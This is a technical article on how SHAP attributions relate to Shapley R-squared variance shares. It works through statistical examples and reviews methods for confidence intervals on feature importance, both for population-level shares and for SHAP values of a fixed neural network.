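Conditional SHAP removes the mismatch over refitting. With only X₂ fixed, the conditional average of f is E[X₁ | X₂ = x₂] = 0.8x₂, which is also the prediction of the regression refitted on X₂ alone. X₂ adds 0.8x₂ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its conditional SHAP value is the average, 0.4x₂. The mean square of that value is 0.16, or 0.08 of Var(Y), which is half of X₂'s R-squared share.

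| | R-squared share | Marginal mean squared SHAP ÷ Var(Y) | Conditional mean squared SHAP ÷ Var(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| X₂ | 0.16 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

The equal totals in the first two columns are a coincidence. If f were x₁ + x₂ with the same correlation, the marginal mean squares would add up to 2, and the variance of f would be 3.6.

Half is missing in the last column because mean squared SHAP averages a feature's gains before squaring them. The share is the average of the mean squared gains from the two orders of entry, which are 0.64 for 0.8x₂ and 0 for the other order, so it is 0.32. For mean squared SHAP, the average gain is 0.4x₂, and the mean of its square is 0.16. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so conditional mean squared SHAP never exceeds the corresponding variance, and it is smaller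 whenever a feature's gain depends on the order of entry.

Squaring before the division fixes this. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* does so for a related method that averages over similar cases in the data, and its squared local values average to the variance-based shares. In the example, the value function becomes the square of the conditional average, so X₂ gets 0.32x₂² at each input, which averages to the required 0.32 over the population. But this is a new attribution in squared units without a sign, and SHAP software does not report it.

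A share of 0.16 for X₂ is reasonable if the aim is to learn about the data, but it would mislead a bank that wants to know which features its model uses, however narrow the interval. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested marginal and conditional SHAP on two tasks. In a loan model, they replaced the top-ranked features with their averages, and the predicted risk of default fell much further with the marginal ranking. In the other task, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. R-squared shares suit this second kind of task.

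### A curved relationship

The third model has a single feature, so correlation between features plays no part. Let Y = X₁² + noise, where X₁ is standard normal and the noise has variance 1. The covariance of X₁ and X₁² is E[X₁³], which is zero because the distribution is symmetric. The best-fitting straight line is therefore flat, and both R-squared and the share of X₁ are zero.

The SHAP value is x₁² − 1, which is f(x) minus the average output. It is 8 at x₁ = 3 and −1 at x₁ = 0. Mean squared SHAP is 2, which is two thirds of Var(Y). More data would not make the R-squared share reflect any of this. The sample R-squared would average about 0.004 with 1,000 observations and approach zero as the sample grew.

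In *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020) use five independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, to demonstrate the problem. The outcome is a sum of the features' squares with weights 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. From samples of 1,000, they estimated an R-squared of 0.0043. The 95% bootstrap interval, 0.001 to 0.013, again excludes the true value of zero. The SHAP value of the fourth feature is 6(x₄² − 1/3), which ranges from −2 to 4.

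If an analyst added X₁² as a separate feature to the regression for the third model, R-squared would be 2/3 and would again match mean squared SHAP. But the analyst would need to know the right transformation, which Fryer and colleagues say one cannot learn from data except in the simplest cases.

A more general fix replaces the straight line with the best prediction of any form. The value of a coalition S is then Var(E[Y | X_S])/Var(Y), the proportion of variance that an ideal model could explain from the features in S. The resulting Shapley values are unrestricted variance shares, which equal the R-squared shares when the best prediction from every coalition is linear.

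With this value function, curvature alone does not make the shares differ from mean squared SHAP values. Suppose the features are independent and f is a sum of curves, one for each feature. Owen and Prieur show that each unrestricted share is the variance of that feature's curve. The SHAP value is the curve's height at xⱼ minus its average height, so mean squared SHAP is the same variance. The identity from the affine case therefore holds here too, but the interval for linear R-squared shares does not cover these unrestricted shares.

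In a curved model, replacing the background data with a single row of averages can also change the SHAP values. Here, that row would have X₁ = 0 and an output of 0, so the SHAP value at x₁ = 3 would be 9 instead of 8.

### An interaction between two features

The fourth model is f(x) = x₁x₂, and the input is (1, 1). Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 in the background, and their covariance is c. The four coalitions have these values:

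- With neither feature fixed, the average output is E[X₁X₂] = c.
- With only x₁ = 1 fixed, it is E[X₂] = 0.
- With only x₂ = 1 fixed, it is E[X₁] = 0.
- With both fixed, it is 1.

Each feature adds 0 − c if it joins first and 1 − 0 if it joins second, so its SHAP value is (1 − c)/2. This is 0.5 when the background features are uncorrelated (c = 0) and 0.1 when their covariance is 0.8 (c = 0.8). The model, the input, and each feature's mean and variance are the same in both cases. An affine model would have the same SHAP values with either background.

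Correlation between features can reverse the sign of a SHAP value. In *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2022) study f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with standardized features. The first feature's SHAP value is x₁ + x₁x₂ minus the correlation between the features. At the input (1, −0.7), it is 0.3 when the features are uncorrelated in the background data, zero when their correlation is 0.3, and −0.5 when it is 0.8.

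Hiabu and colleagues call the SHAP value of zero misleading because the first feature clearly affects the output. They split it into a main effect of 0.4 and a contribution of −0.4 from the interaction. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that variance shares cannot cancel like this, because adding a feature never lowers the explained variance. A feature's share could therefore be clearly positive when its SHAP value at the input of interest is exactly zero.

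Suppose the features in the product example f = x₁x₂ are independent standard normals. Neither feature is correlated with the output, so both linear R-squared shares are zero. The unrestricted shares are each 1/2, because the variance of f is 1 and one feature alone explains none of it, while the two together explain all of it. Each SHAP value is x₁x₂/2, which has a mean square of 1/4. Mean squared SHAP is therefore half the unrestricted share, even though the features are independent and the value function allows any curve.

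### The exact relation for independent features

The factor of a half follows from a general identity. When the features are independent, f splits into a constant and one term f_u for each group u of features. Statisticians call this split the functional ANOVA. The terms for single features are main effects and the rest are interactions, and all the terms are uncorrelated with one another. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2022), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, explain that SHAP divides each term equally among the features in its group:

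φⱼ(x) = Σ over groups u containing j of f_u(x) / |u|.

Write σ_u² for the variance of f_u. Because the terms are uncorrelated, squaring this sum and averaging it over the population leaves only the squared terms:

mean squared SHAP of j = Σ over groups u containing j of σ_u² / |u|².

Owen and Prieur give the corresponding formula for the unrestricted share:

unrestricted share of j × Var(Y) = Σ over groups u containing j of σ_u² / |u|.

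The two sums differ only in the power of |u|. Both count a main effect in full. For a two-way interaction, each feature's share includes half of the interaction's variance, while its mean squared SHAP value includes a quarter. For a three-way interaction, the fractions are a third and a ninth. The two measures are equal if and only if feature j takes part in no interaction.

If the two features in the function that Hiabu and colleagues study are independent, each main effect has a variance of 1 and the interaction 2x₁x₂ has a variance of 4. Each unrestricted share is then 1 + 4/2 = 3 units of variance, while each mean squared SHAP value is 1 + 4/4 = 2.

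The formulas also bound mean squared SHAP. If no interaction involves more than q features, a feature's mean squared SHAP is at least 1/q of the variance assigned by its share and at most all of that variance. For a model with only pairwise interactions (q = 2), an interval from 0.3 to 0.4 for an unrestricted share would put mean squared SHAP between 0.15 and 0.4 of Var(Y). These bounds are loose but valid, provided that the features are independent and the interval covers the unrestricted share.

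With correlated features, SHAP still divides each term equally if the terms come from the same value function as the SHAP values. But the terms are then generally correlated, so their variances no longer add up to the total variance. The limits can fail badly in this case. For example, the share of the ignored feature X₂ represents 0.32 units of variance, but its marginal mean squared SHAP is zero.

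### Which condition fails in each example

None of these gaps is a sampling error, so a narrower confidence interval for the share would not close them. The table compares the two quantities and shows which condition makes them differ.

| Example and feature | Linear share × Var(Y) | Mean squared SHAP | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X₁ + X₂, independent: X₁ | 4 | 4 | Nothing for the average, but averaging hides the size and sign at each input |
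| X₁ only, correlation 0.8: X₂, marginal SHAP | 0.32 | 0 | Correlation, because the share refits the model and SHAP does not |
| The same, conditional SHAP | 0.32 | 0.16 | Averaging, because SHAP averages over orders before squaring |
| X₁² | 0 | 2 | Nonlinearity |
| X₁X₂, independent: X₁ | 0 | 0.25 | Nonlinearity, and then interaction, since the unrestricted share still gives 0.5 |

An unrestricted value function lets R-squared shares account for nonlinearity, but it does not make them SHAP values. Whitehouse and colleagues therefore treat the existing confidence interval methods for Shapley R-squared shares in flexible models as a separate line of work. Those methods do not apply to mean absolute or mean squared SHAP, or to the SHAP value of a single prediction.

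## Intervals for R-squared shares without a linear model

A generalized additive model sums one term per feature, as linear regression does, but each term can be a smooth curve. Its prediction is f(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), usually on the log-odds scale if the outcome is yes-or-no. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti (2024) derived Shapley shares for these models, and a confidence interval for each share, in *An exact game-theoretic variable importance index for generalized additive models*. Computing the shares doesn't require enumerating coalitions of features.

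### Shares and intervals for additive models

The value of a coalition S is the variance of the partial sum of the curves in S. The curves stay as they are when other features are absent, so there is no refitting. When feature j joins S, the variance changes by the variance of its own curve plus twice its covariance with each curve already in S. Every other feature comes before j in exactly half of the orders, which cancels the factor of two. The share is therefore

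φⱼ = Var(fⱼ(Xⱼ)) + Σ over k ≠ j of Cov(fⱼ(Xⱼ), fₖ(Xₖ)) = Cov(fⱼ(Xⱼ), f(X)).

These shares add up to the variance of the predictions. If the features are independent, they equal the unrestricted variance shares, but correlation separates the two. Take f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, where both features are normal with variance 1 and have a correlation of 0.8:

| | Refitted share × Var(Y) | Covariance share | Marginal mean squared SHAP |
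|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.44 | 2.40 | 4 |
| X₂ | 0.36 | −0.60 | 1 |
| Total | 1.80 | 1.80 | 5 |

The covariance share of X₂ is negative because its term mostly offsets the larger term for X₁. Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti compare such a feature to an investment that hedges a risk.

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is its curve's deviation from the curve's average, so the feature's covariance share is the population average of the product of that SHAP value and the prediction's deviation from its own average. An interval for the share is therefore an interval for a summary of the model's SHAP values, but this summary does not measure their size.

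To get the interval, the analyst first computes a product for each observation: the curve's deviation from its mean times the prediction's deviation from its mean. The average of these products estimates the share, and their standard deviation divided by √n is the standard error. The interval is asymptotic and requires independent observations. It also treats the fitted curves as fixed, so it leaves out the error in estimating them.

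That omission matters in one of the paper's applications, which uses 16,599 observations of an F16 aircraft's elevator controls. The feature with the largest share, Sa, had a narrow interval even though it was not statistically significant in the additive model. Its true curve could have been flat, but the interval was computed as if the estimated curve were exact.

Khorrami Chokami and Rabitti also suggest dropping features whose share is below some threshold, typically 1% of the total variance. Their simulation had 1,500 observations and 150 features, four of which affected the outcome. The 1% rule selected exactly those features at all four correlation levels tested. By contrast, when the features were uncorrelated, 20 of the 146 irrelevant ones had p-values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about seven. The simulation did not measure the interval's coverage.

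The rule can fail when curves offset each other. If the correlation in the example above were 0.5 instead of 0.8, the share of X₂ would be exactly zero. Dropping its term would still change every prediction by x₂ and raise the variance of the predictions from 3 to 4.

### Known functions with interactions

The closed form does not hold when features interact. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) considers this case for engineering simulators, where the function is known but may be slow to run. It estimates the unrestricted variance shares, known in sensitivity analysis as Shapley effects.

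The algorithm, by Song, Nelson and Staum, draws random orders of the inputs and uses simulation to estimate the conditional variance as it adds each input. With ten inputs, 1,000 orders and three runs per conditional variance, this takes 27,000 simulator runs, plus those for the total variance. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque add a bootstrap interval for the simulation error. If a faster statistical approximation replaces the simulator, their interval also accounts for the approximation's error.

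A trained neural network is also a function that an analyst can run at will, so the same approach could give intervals for shares of the variance in its output. But the approach requires drawing some inputs conditional on the others, which is difficult with only a table of data. The shares could still credit features that the network ignores.

### The best achievable predictiveness

The true function is usually unknown. *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* (Williamson and Feng, 2020) defines the value of a coalition as the highest predictiveness that any function of its features could reach in the population. The resulting Shapley value is called the Shapley population variable importance measure (SPVIM). Predictiveness can be R-squared, classification accuracy, or the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a randomly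 chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. With R-squared, the Shapley values are the unrestricted variance shares.

This definition does not refer to any particular model, and models are used only for estimation. For each coalition of features, the analyst trains a flexible model on those features using part of the data, then measures its predictiveness on the rest. Cross-fitting rotates the parts so that every observation is used for both training and evaluation.

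Training 2ᵈ models is infeasible for more than a few features, so Williamson and Feng use the fact that Shapley values are also the coefficients of a weighted regression. Each coalition is one data point, its value is the response, and the predictors indicate which features it contains. A coalition of size s gets a weight of one over the number of ways to choose s − 1 items from d − 2. Two constraints make the fit exact for the empty and the full coalition.

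In the earlier example with an ignored feature, the R-squared was 0.50 for X₁ alone, 0.32 for X₂ alone and 0.50 for both. The regression finds the two shares that add up to 0.50 and are as close as possible to 0.50 and 0.32. Those two values sum to 0.82, which is 0.32 above the total, so least squares subtracts half of the excess from each. The resulting shares are 0.34 and 0.16, the same as those from averaging over orders.

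Because the shares are regression coefficients, they can be estimated from a random sample of coalitions. The procedure draws m coalitions with probabilities proportional to their weights, trains a model for each distinct one, and solves the regression with the two constraints.

### Two sources of error in one interval

The estimate differs from the true share because the data are a sample and because the coalitions are a sample. Williamson and Feng prove that in large samples the two errors simply add up, with a remainder small enough to ignore. If m = γn, the variance of the estimated share is approximately

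(A + B/γ) / n,

where A comes from the data and B from the choice of coalitions. The 95% interval follows in the usual way, with estimates of A and B plugged in.

The formula shows why the number of coalitions should grow in proportion to n. With far fewer coalitions, the coalition error would dominate. Using far more would make that error negligible without reducing the data error A/n, so most of the extra training would be wasted.

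The theorem also requires that, for every coalition, the model's prediction error relative to the best possible predictor shrink faster than n^(−1/4). This rate suffices because predictiveness is flat at its maximum, so a small model error lowers it only in proportion to the error squared. With 10,000 observations, n^(−1/4) is 0.1 and its square is 0.01, which is the size of ordinary sampling error, 1/√n. If the model converges faster than n^(−1/4), the bias it adds becomes negligible relative to sampling error as n grows. Whitehouse and colleagues note that the estimator does not carry over to averages of SHAP values, because model error affects those in proportion to the error itself.

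The required rate is hard to achieve when there are many features. Verdinelli and Wasserman express it as a smoothness condition: the regression function must have more than about d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of features, so 37 features require more than 18. Models with a simpler structure can do better, and Williamson and Feng cite additive models as meeting the condition. Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, do not necessarily meet it.

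### Testing whether a feature has any importance

When the true share is zero, the data component A vanishes, which is the same boundary problem as in the linear case. Williamson and Feng therefore use a separate test. They estimate the feature's share plus the predictiveness of a model with no features on one part of the data, then subtract an estimate of the no-feature model's predictiveness from the other part. The two estimates come from different observations, so their errors do not cancel. They can also test whether the share exceeds a chosen minimum δ.

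For accuracy, the score of a model with no features varies from sample to sample because it depends on how common the majority class is. For R-squared, that score is essentially zero in every sample, so splitting adds little variation and most of the remaining noise comes from sampling coalitions.

Verdinelli and Wasserman wrote in 2023 that, to their knowledge, no one had found an interval with correct coverage and ideal width both when the true value is zero and when it is near zero. They widen the interval at each end by the outcome's standard deviation divided by √n. For an outcome with variance 1 and 1,000 observations, this adds 0.032 to each side, which is more than three times a share of 0.01. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) still lists the problem as a difficulty for Shapley measures.

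### A simulation with 200 features

Williamson and Feng tested the interval on normally distributed data with 200 features, three of which affect the outcome through step functions. Four others are related to the outcome only through their correlation with one of these three, and the other 193 are noise. They simulated 1,000 datasets at each of five sample sizes from 500 to 4,000. For each dataset of n observations, they drew 2n coalitions and used boosted trees with five-fold cross-fitting.

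| Feature | Role | True share of R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | Direct effect | 0.19 |
| X₃ | Direct effect | 0.29 |
| X₅ | Direct effect | 0.23 |
| X₁₁ | Correlation of 0.7 with X₁ | 0.04 |
| X₁₂ and X₁₃ | Correlation of 0.3 with X₃ | 0.01 each |
| X₁₄ | Correlation of 0.05 with X₅ | About 0 |

Coverage of the 95% intervals rose to the stated level as the samples grew. The test rejected at the nominal rate for a noise feature and almost always detected the three direct effects. It had little power for the four indirectly related features, especially in small samples. The setting suits the method because the true function is a sum of one-feature steps, and each single-split tree is such a step.

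The estimated shares also matched the true shares' ranking of the features more closely than mean absolute SHAP did. But this comparison treats the true shares as the correct answer, and mean absolute SHAP measures something different. X₁ and X₅ each move the expected outcome up or down by 1, with an average of zero, so both have a mean absolute SHAP of 1 for the true function. Their shares differ, at 0.19 and 0.23, because X₁ loses some credit to X₁₁, which has a SHAP value of zero for the true function.

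### Deaths in intensive care

The application uses 4,000 intensive care records to predict whether the patient died in hospital. The 37 features include age, weight, and the minimum, average and maximum of measurements such as heart rate over the first 48 hours. Williamson and Feng measured predictiveness by AUC and ran the analysis once with boosted trees and once with ensembles of five neural networks.

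Both versions ranked a summary of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for the level of consciousness, as the most important feature. This summary was the average score for the trees and the maximum for the networks. The intervals were quite wide.

Each analysis trained models for only 119 distinct coalitions and took two hours, compared with about 20 hours for Kernel SHAP. That number is hard to reconcile with the theorem. With 37 features, three quarters of the draws should contain between 2 and 35 features, so 4,000 draws would give roughly 3,000 distinct coalitions. Williamson and Feng must have made far fewer draws than one per record, or sampled very small and very large coalitions more often than the stated weights imply. They do not explain the difference. If the draws did not follow the stated weights, the theorem does not guarantee the intervals' coverage.

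The rankings from trees and networks agreed much better for population importance than for mean absolute SHAP. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.71 for population importance and 0.37 for SHAP. This means the two rankings put about 86% and 69% of feature pairs, respectively, in the same order.

Williamson and Feng conclude that SHAP is a poor proxy for population importance. Their result does not show that the SHAP values misdescribed the models. The two sets of population estimates should agree because they have the same target. But two models can make similar predictions from different features, especially when the features include three summaries of the same measurement, and their SHAP values should then differ.

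### When mean absolute SHAP can stand in for the share

The supplement to Williamson and Feng gives a condition under which a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most a constant c times its share, so a large mean absolute SHAP value implies a large share. The SHAP values are built from the best predictor for each coalition, which makes them conditional SHAP values of the true regression function. The condition is that whenever feature j joins a coalition, the average absolute change in the prediction is at most c times the gain in predictiveness. Averaging over coalitions then gives the bound. According to the supplement, the condition holds for convex measures such as mean squared error.

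The constant can be large, however. Under squared error, a feature that moves every prediction by 0.1 has a gain of only 0.01, so c must be at least 10. For unrestricted R-squared shares, a bound without a constant follows from the fact that an average absolute value never exceeds the root mean square:

conditional mean absolute SHAP of j ≤ √(share of j × Var(Y)).

A feature with a small mean absolute SHAP can still have a large share. Suppose an independent feature raises the outcome by 10 for 1% of people and has no effect on the rest. Its mean absolute SHAP is about 0.2, yet it accounts for about one unit of variance. A feature that moves everyone's outcome up or down by 0.2 with equal probability has the same mean absolute SHAP but accounts for only 0.04 units.

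The bound also fails for marginal SHAP. Let f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, with standard normal features whose correlation is 0.99. The two terms nearly cancel, so the variance of f is only 2, and each feature's share accounts for 1 of that. The bound is therefore 1, but the marginal mean absolute SHAP of each feature is about 8.

### Whether the share is worth the cost

Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt that these shares are worth the computation, which can mean refitting a model thousands of times. They prefer LOCO (leave out covariates), which refits the full model only once per feature, without that feature, and measures how much predictive accuracy falls. The Shapley share is a weighted average of LOCO scores over all submodels. They also ask why a feature's importance should depend on its contribution to small submodels, most of which predict poorly.

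In the example with the ignored feature X₂, LOCO gives X₂ zero and X₁ 0.18, the difference between 0.50 and 0.32. SHAP also gives X₂ zero, but the LOCO score for X₁ is low because X₂ can partly replace it. If two features are exact copies, LOCO gives both zero, however predictive they are. Williamson and Feng see equal credit for such copies as an advantage of the Shapley share. Verdinelli and Wasserman reply that spreading the credit does not necessarily solve the problem of correlation. They recommend a version of LOCO that divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features cannot predict. In the example, this version gives X₁ the square of its true coefficient.

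*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) focuses on LOCO and a related measure because they are easier to compute and their confidence intervals are easier to construct. It keeps Shapley values as a benchmark. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) develops bootstrap confidence sets for Shapley measures of which features explain differences in a treatment's effect between people.

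### What an interval for population importance certifies

An interval of this kind estimates how much a feature could contribute to prediction in the population, given the best possible use of the data. If a hospital deployed a network that ignored the coma scale, the interval for the coma scale would not change, because other models could still use the score to predict deaths. A network might also rely heavily on a feature that has no predictive value in the population, and a correct interval for that feature's share would not reveal this.

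The intensive-care study trained neural networks on different coalitions of features to estimate a property of patients, and the interval describes that property, not any of the networks. The hospital would deploy only one network, trained on all the features, and the estimand does not depend on that network's individual predictions.

This makes the interval useful for deciding which measurements to collect, but it does not show which ones a doctor should try to change. Williamson and Feng warn against reading the shares as causal effects. They also doubt that valid inference is possible for a feature's importance at a single observation.

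### Replacing R-squared with a measure of dependence

Fryer and colleagues (2021) replace R-squared with measures of statistical dependence, mainly the distance correlation, so they don't need to fit a model. To calculate the distance correlation, they take the distances between all pairs of observations, once in the outcome and once in the features, centre both tables of distances, and measure how closely the tables vary together. In the population, the distance correlation is zero only if the outcome and the features are independent.

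They demonstrate it on an outcome that is 1 when exactly one of two fair coin flips is 1. Neither flip alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it. In 10,000 simulated cases, the pair had a value of 0.53, and each flip received half of it. The built-in importance score of XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, assigned all the importance to one flip. Unrestricted R-squared shares would also be equal, at 0.5 each, but estimating them requires a model flexible enough to find the pattern.

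A dependence measure can also detect effects that R-squared misses even with an ideal model. If a feature changes only the spread of the outcome and not its average, its unrestricted R-squared share is zero, but the distance correlation is not. But the resulting shares are harder to interpret. They are not proportions of variance, and Fryer and colleagues note that the distance correlation tends to be larger for linear relationships than for nonlinear ones. A ranking can therefore partly reflect the shape of each relationship.

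Because the calculation involves no model, an analyst can apply it to the outcomes, to a model's predictions and to its residuals, and compare the results. Fryer and colleagues fitted a linear regression to data in which a feature X₃ had an effect only when two binary features, X₄ and X₅, were both 1. The predictions depended more on X₃ than the outcomes did, and less on X₄ and X₅. After they added the interaction to the regression, the differences were no longer significant.

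The paper also applies the method to a boosted-tree model of mortality, trained on equal numbers of men and women from a US health survey. Among women in the test data, the predictions depended less on systolic blood pressure than the actual survival times did. Among men, the difference was not significant. The paper presents this as a proof of concept, not a medical finding.

The paper computes its error bands from 100 bootstrap resamples and gives no theorem or simulation to establish their coverage. The usual sample distance correlation is positive even when the variables are independent, so a bootstrap interval for a coalition's value can wrongly exclude zero, as it can for R-squared.

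In this approach, only the attributions for predictions concern a fitted model's output. They still measure association in the data, so, like R-squared shares, they can be nonzero for a feature the model doesn't use.

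## A fixed neural network explained with a sample of background data

Unlike an R-squared share, a SHAP attribution for a fixed network describes only that network, which the analyst can run on any input. The only errors therefore come from sampling the background data and, often, from sampling the coalitions (subsets of features). Standard confidence intervals can account for both sources of error, however nonlinear the network is.

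### An average over background points

For a network f, an input x and a single background point r, let v_r(S) be the network's output when the features in S come from x and all the others come from r. The Shapley formula applied to v_r gives feature j a single-point value φⱼ(r).

SHAP instead uses v(S), the average of v_r(S) over the background distribution. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of coalition values, and its weights do not depend on r. Averaging the coalition values first therefore gives the same result as averaging the single-point values afterwards:

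φⱼ = E[φⱼ(R)], where R is a random background point.

Merrick and Taly's interval relies on this identity, which holds for any f. The identity does not hold for conditional SHAP, where the distribution of the absent features changes with the coalition, so one background point cannot be used for all coalitions.

A SHAP value estimated from n background points is thus an ordinary sample mean. If the points are independent and the single-point values have a finite variance, the central limit theorem gives the 95% interval

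φ̄ⱼ ± 1.96 sⱼ/√n,

where φ̄ⱼ and sⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the single-point values. The variance is always finite if the output is a probability. It is also finite for a network built from rectified linear units, the most common kind, provided that the features have finite variances, because the output of such a network grows at most in proportion to its inputs.

In the product model f(x) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), feature 1 adds r₂ − r₁r₂ if it joins first and 1 − r₁ if it joins second. Its single-point value is the average of the two:

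φ₁(r) = ½(1 − r₁)(1 + r₂).

If the background features are independent standard normals, this has a mean of 0.5, the SHAP value found earlier. The mean of its square is ¼ × 2 × 2 = 1, so its variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The 95% interval is therefore 0.5 ± 0.17 with 100 background points and 0.5 ± 0.054 with 1,000. An analyst who didn't know the variance would estimate it from the same points. With 100 points, the interval's coverage would then be about 94% instead of 95%, because the single-point values are skewed.

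Nonlinearity affects the width of the interval. For an affine model, the single-point value is wⱼ(xⱼ − rⱼ), whose variance is the same at every input. For the product model, the variance is (x₁² + x₂² + 1)/4, which is 0.25 at (0, 0) and 4.75 at (3, 3), so a background sample large enough for one prediction may be too small for another.

### A guarantee at the actual sample size

If the network's output lies between 0 and 1, the Hoeffding interval from the hiring example applies. Each single-point value has a range of length 2, so the probability that the mean of n independent values is off by t or more is at most

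2 exp(−2nt²/2²) = 2 exp(−nt²/2).

Setting this to 0.05 gives t = √(2 ln 40 / n), or about 2.72/√n. The half-width is 0.27 with 100 points and 0.086 with 1,000.

These widths allow for the worst case, in which the single-point values are all −1 or 1. The empirical Bernstein inequality also has guaranteed coverage but uses the sample variance, which helps once the sample is large. The table gives the half-widths of the three 95% intervals when the single-point values have a standard deviation of 0.1:

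| Background points | Normal approximation | Empirical Bernstein | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.027 |

Neither guaranteed interval applies to the product model, because its output has no limits. When the range is unknown, one background point in a million could have a value large enough to shift the average, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly miss it.

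### Conditions on the background sample

The points must be independent draws from the distribution the analyst intends as the background. K-means centres are not such draws, so the spread of their single-point values does not measure the error.

Training data should not be reused as the background, because the argument treats the network as fixed while the background points vary, and a network depends on the points that trained it. As an extreme case, suppose a network with one feature outputs 1 for every training value and 0 for everything else. For a new input, the output is 0 and the population average is essentially 0, so the SHAP value is essentially 0. With training rows as the background, every single-point value is 0 − 1 = −1, so the interval contains only −1, and adding more training rows would not help. The analyst needs data that played no part in training or model selection.

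The problem disappears if the training table itself is the intended background. Random draws from the table then give a valid interval for the SHAP value relative to that table, and using every row removes the error from sampling the background. But the interval is not valid for the SHAP value relative to the population from which the table was sampled.

Reporting many features also requires a correction. With ten separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its target can be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction uses 99.5% intervals, which makes the normal intervals 43% wider and raises the Hoeffding half-width with 100 points from 0.27 to 0.35. A bank that explains 1,000 decisions with ten features each needs 10,000 intervals. The normal multiplier rises from 1.96 to 4.56, which is so far into the tail that the normal approximation may be poor. With 1,000 background points,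 the Hoeffding half-width for all 10,000 intervals is 0.16.

### Choosing the points instead of drawing them

With independent sampling, halving the error takes four times as many points. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) instead selects points with kernel thinning, which looks for a small subset whose averages stay close to those of the full data for a wide class of smooth functions. In experiments on more than 50 datasets, this method often needed only a half to a third as many points as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

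The selected points are not independent, so the standard-error formula no longer applies. Baniecki and colleagues bound the error in a coalition's value by the model's largest absolute output times a distance between the two data distributions. But their distance is the square root of the integrated squared difference between the densities, which can make the bound smaller than the actual error. Suppose one sample is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the other from 100 to 200, and the model outputs 0 below 100 and 1 above it. The average outputs differ by 1, but the bound is only 0.14. The method can still improve an estimate, but this bound cannot be used as its error bar.

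### Too many coalitions to evaluate

Computing a single-point value exactly requires the network's output for all 2ᵈ coalitions. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, avoid this by sampling. For each draw, they pick a random feature order and a random background point, then measure how much the output changes when feature j joins. The average of m draws is unbiased and approximately normal, with variance σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single draw.

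Draws are noisier for some features than for others, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimate σ² for each feature during sampling and give the next draw to the feature whose expected error it would reduce most. They also use a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws do. Because its points are not independent, σ²/m no longer measures the error.

In the product model at (1, 1), a draw for feature 1 is r₂(1 − r₁) if feature 1 comes first in the order and 1 − r₁ if it comes second. The variance of a draw is 1.75, of which 0.75 comes from the background and 1 from the order. With 1,000 draws, the half-width of the confidence interval is 0.082, compared with 0.054 when the analyst evaluates every coalition for each of 1,000 background points.

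Merrick and Taly's combined interval allows several orders per background point. The analyst averages over the orders at each point and applies the usual formula to these averages. With N points and k orders for each, the variance in this example is (0.75 + 1/k)/N. With 1,000 draws, the half-width is 0.18 for 100 points with ten orders each, but 0.082 for 1,000 points with one order each. If background data are plentiful, it is better to pair each order with a new point.

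The interval is valid only if the program draws new orders for each background point. If it drew a single order, in which feature 1 came first, and used it for every point, the estimate would be the average of r₂(1 − r₁), which approaches 0 instead of 0.5. A larger background sample would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

### Intervals for Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP draws one set of coalitions and uses it to estimate all the SHAP values at once. For each coalition, it averages the network's output over the whole background sample. It then fits the weighted regression that Williamson and Feng also use. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, derive intervals for the error from sampling these coalitions.

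The regression uses two quantities from the sampled coalitions, a matrix that records which features occur together and an average that involves the coalitions' values. Covert and Lee calculate the matrix's exact expectation and use it in place of the sampled matrix. The resulting estimator is unbiased, and the central limit theorem gives it an interval whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n coalitions.

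This version is far less efficient than the original, however. The table shows how many coalitions each version needs for the same accuracy, relative to the best one:

| Version | Census income | Bank marketing | German Credit | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| Original | 13 | 7 | 14 | 2.5 |
| Original, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

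Paired sampling draws each coalition together with its complement, the set of all features outside it. The original version's advantage is clearest when v is additive, meaning that each feature adds the same amount to every coalition. Its regression then fits perfectly, so it recovers the exact SHAP values from any sample with enough different coalitions. The unbiased version still has sampling error because its exact matrix does not match the coalitions in the sample.

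Covert and Lee therefore recommend the original version, although they have not proved its normality or the 1/n rate for its variance. In their experiments the variance did fall as 1/n, so they estimate it from several smaller runs and scale the result down. The original estimator is a smooth function of sample averages, so the delta method, which also underlies the interval for R-squared shares, supports the same approximation in large samples.

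The stopping rule ends sampling when the largest standard error falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest SHAP values. Halving this fraction requires about four times as many coalitions.

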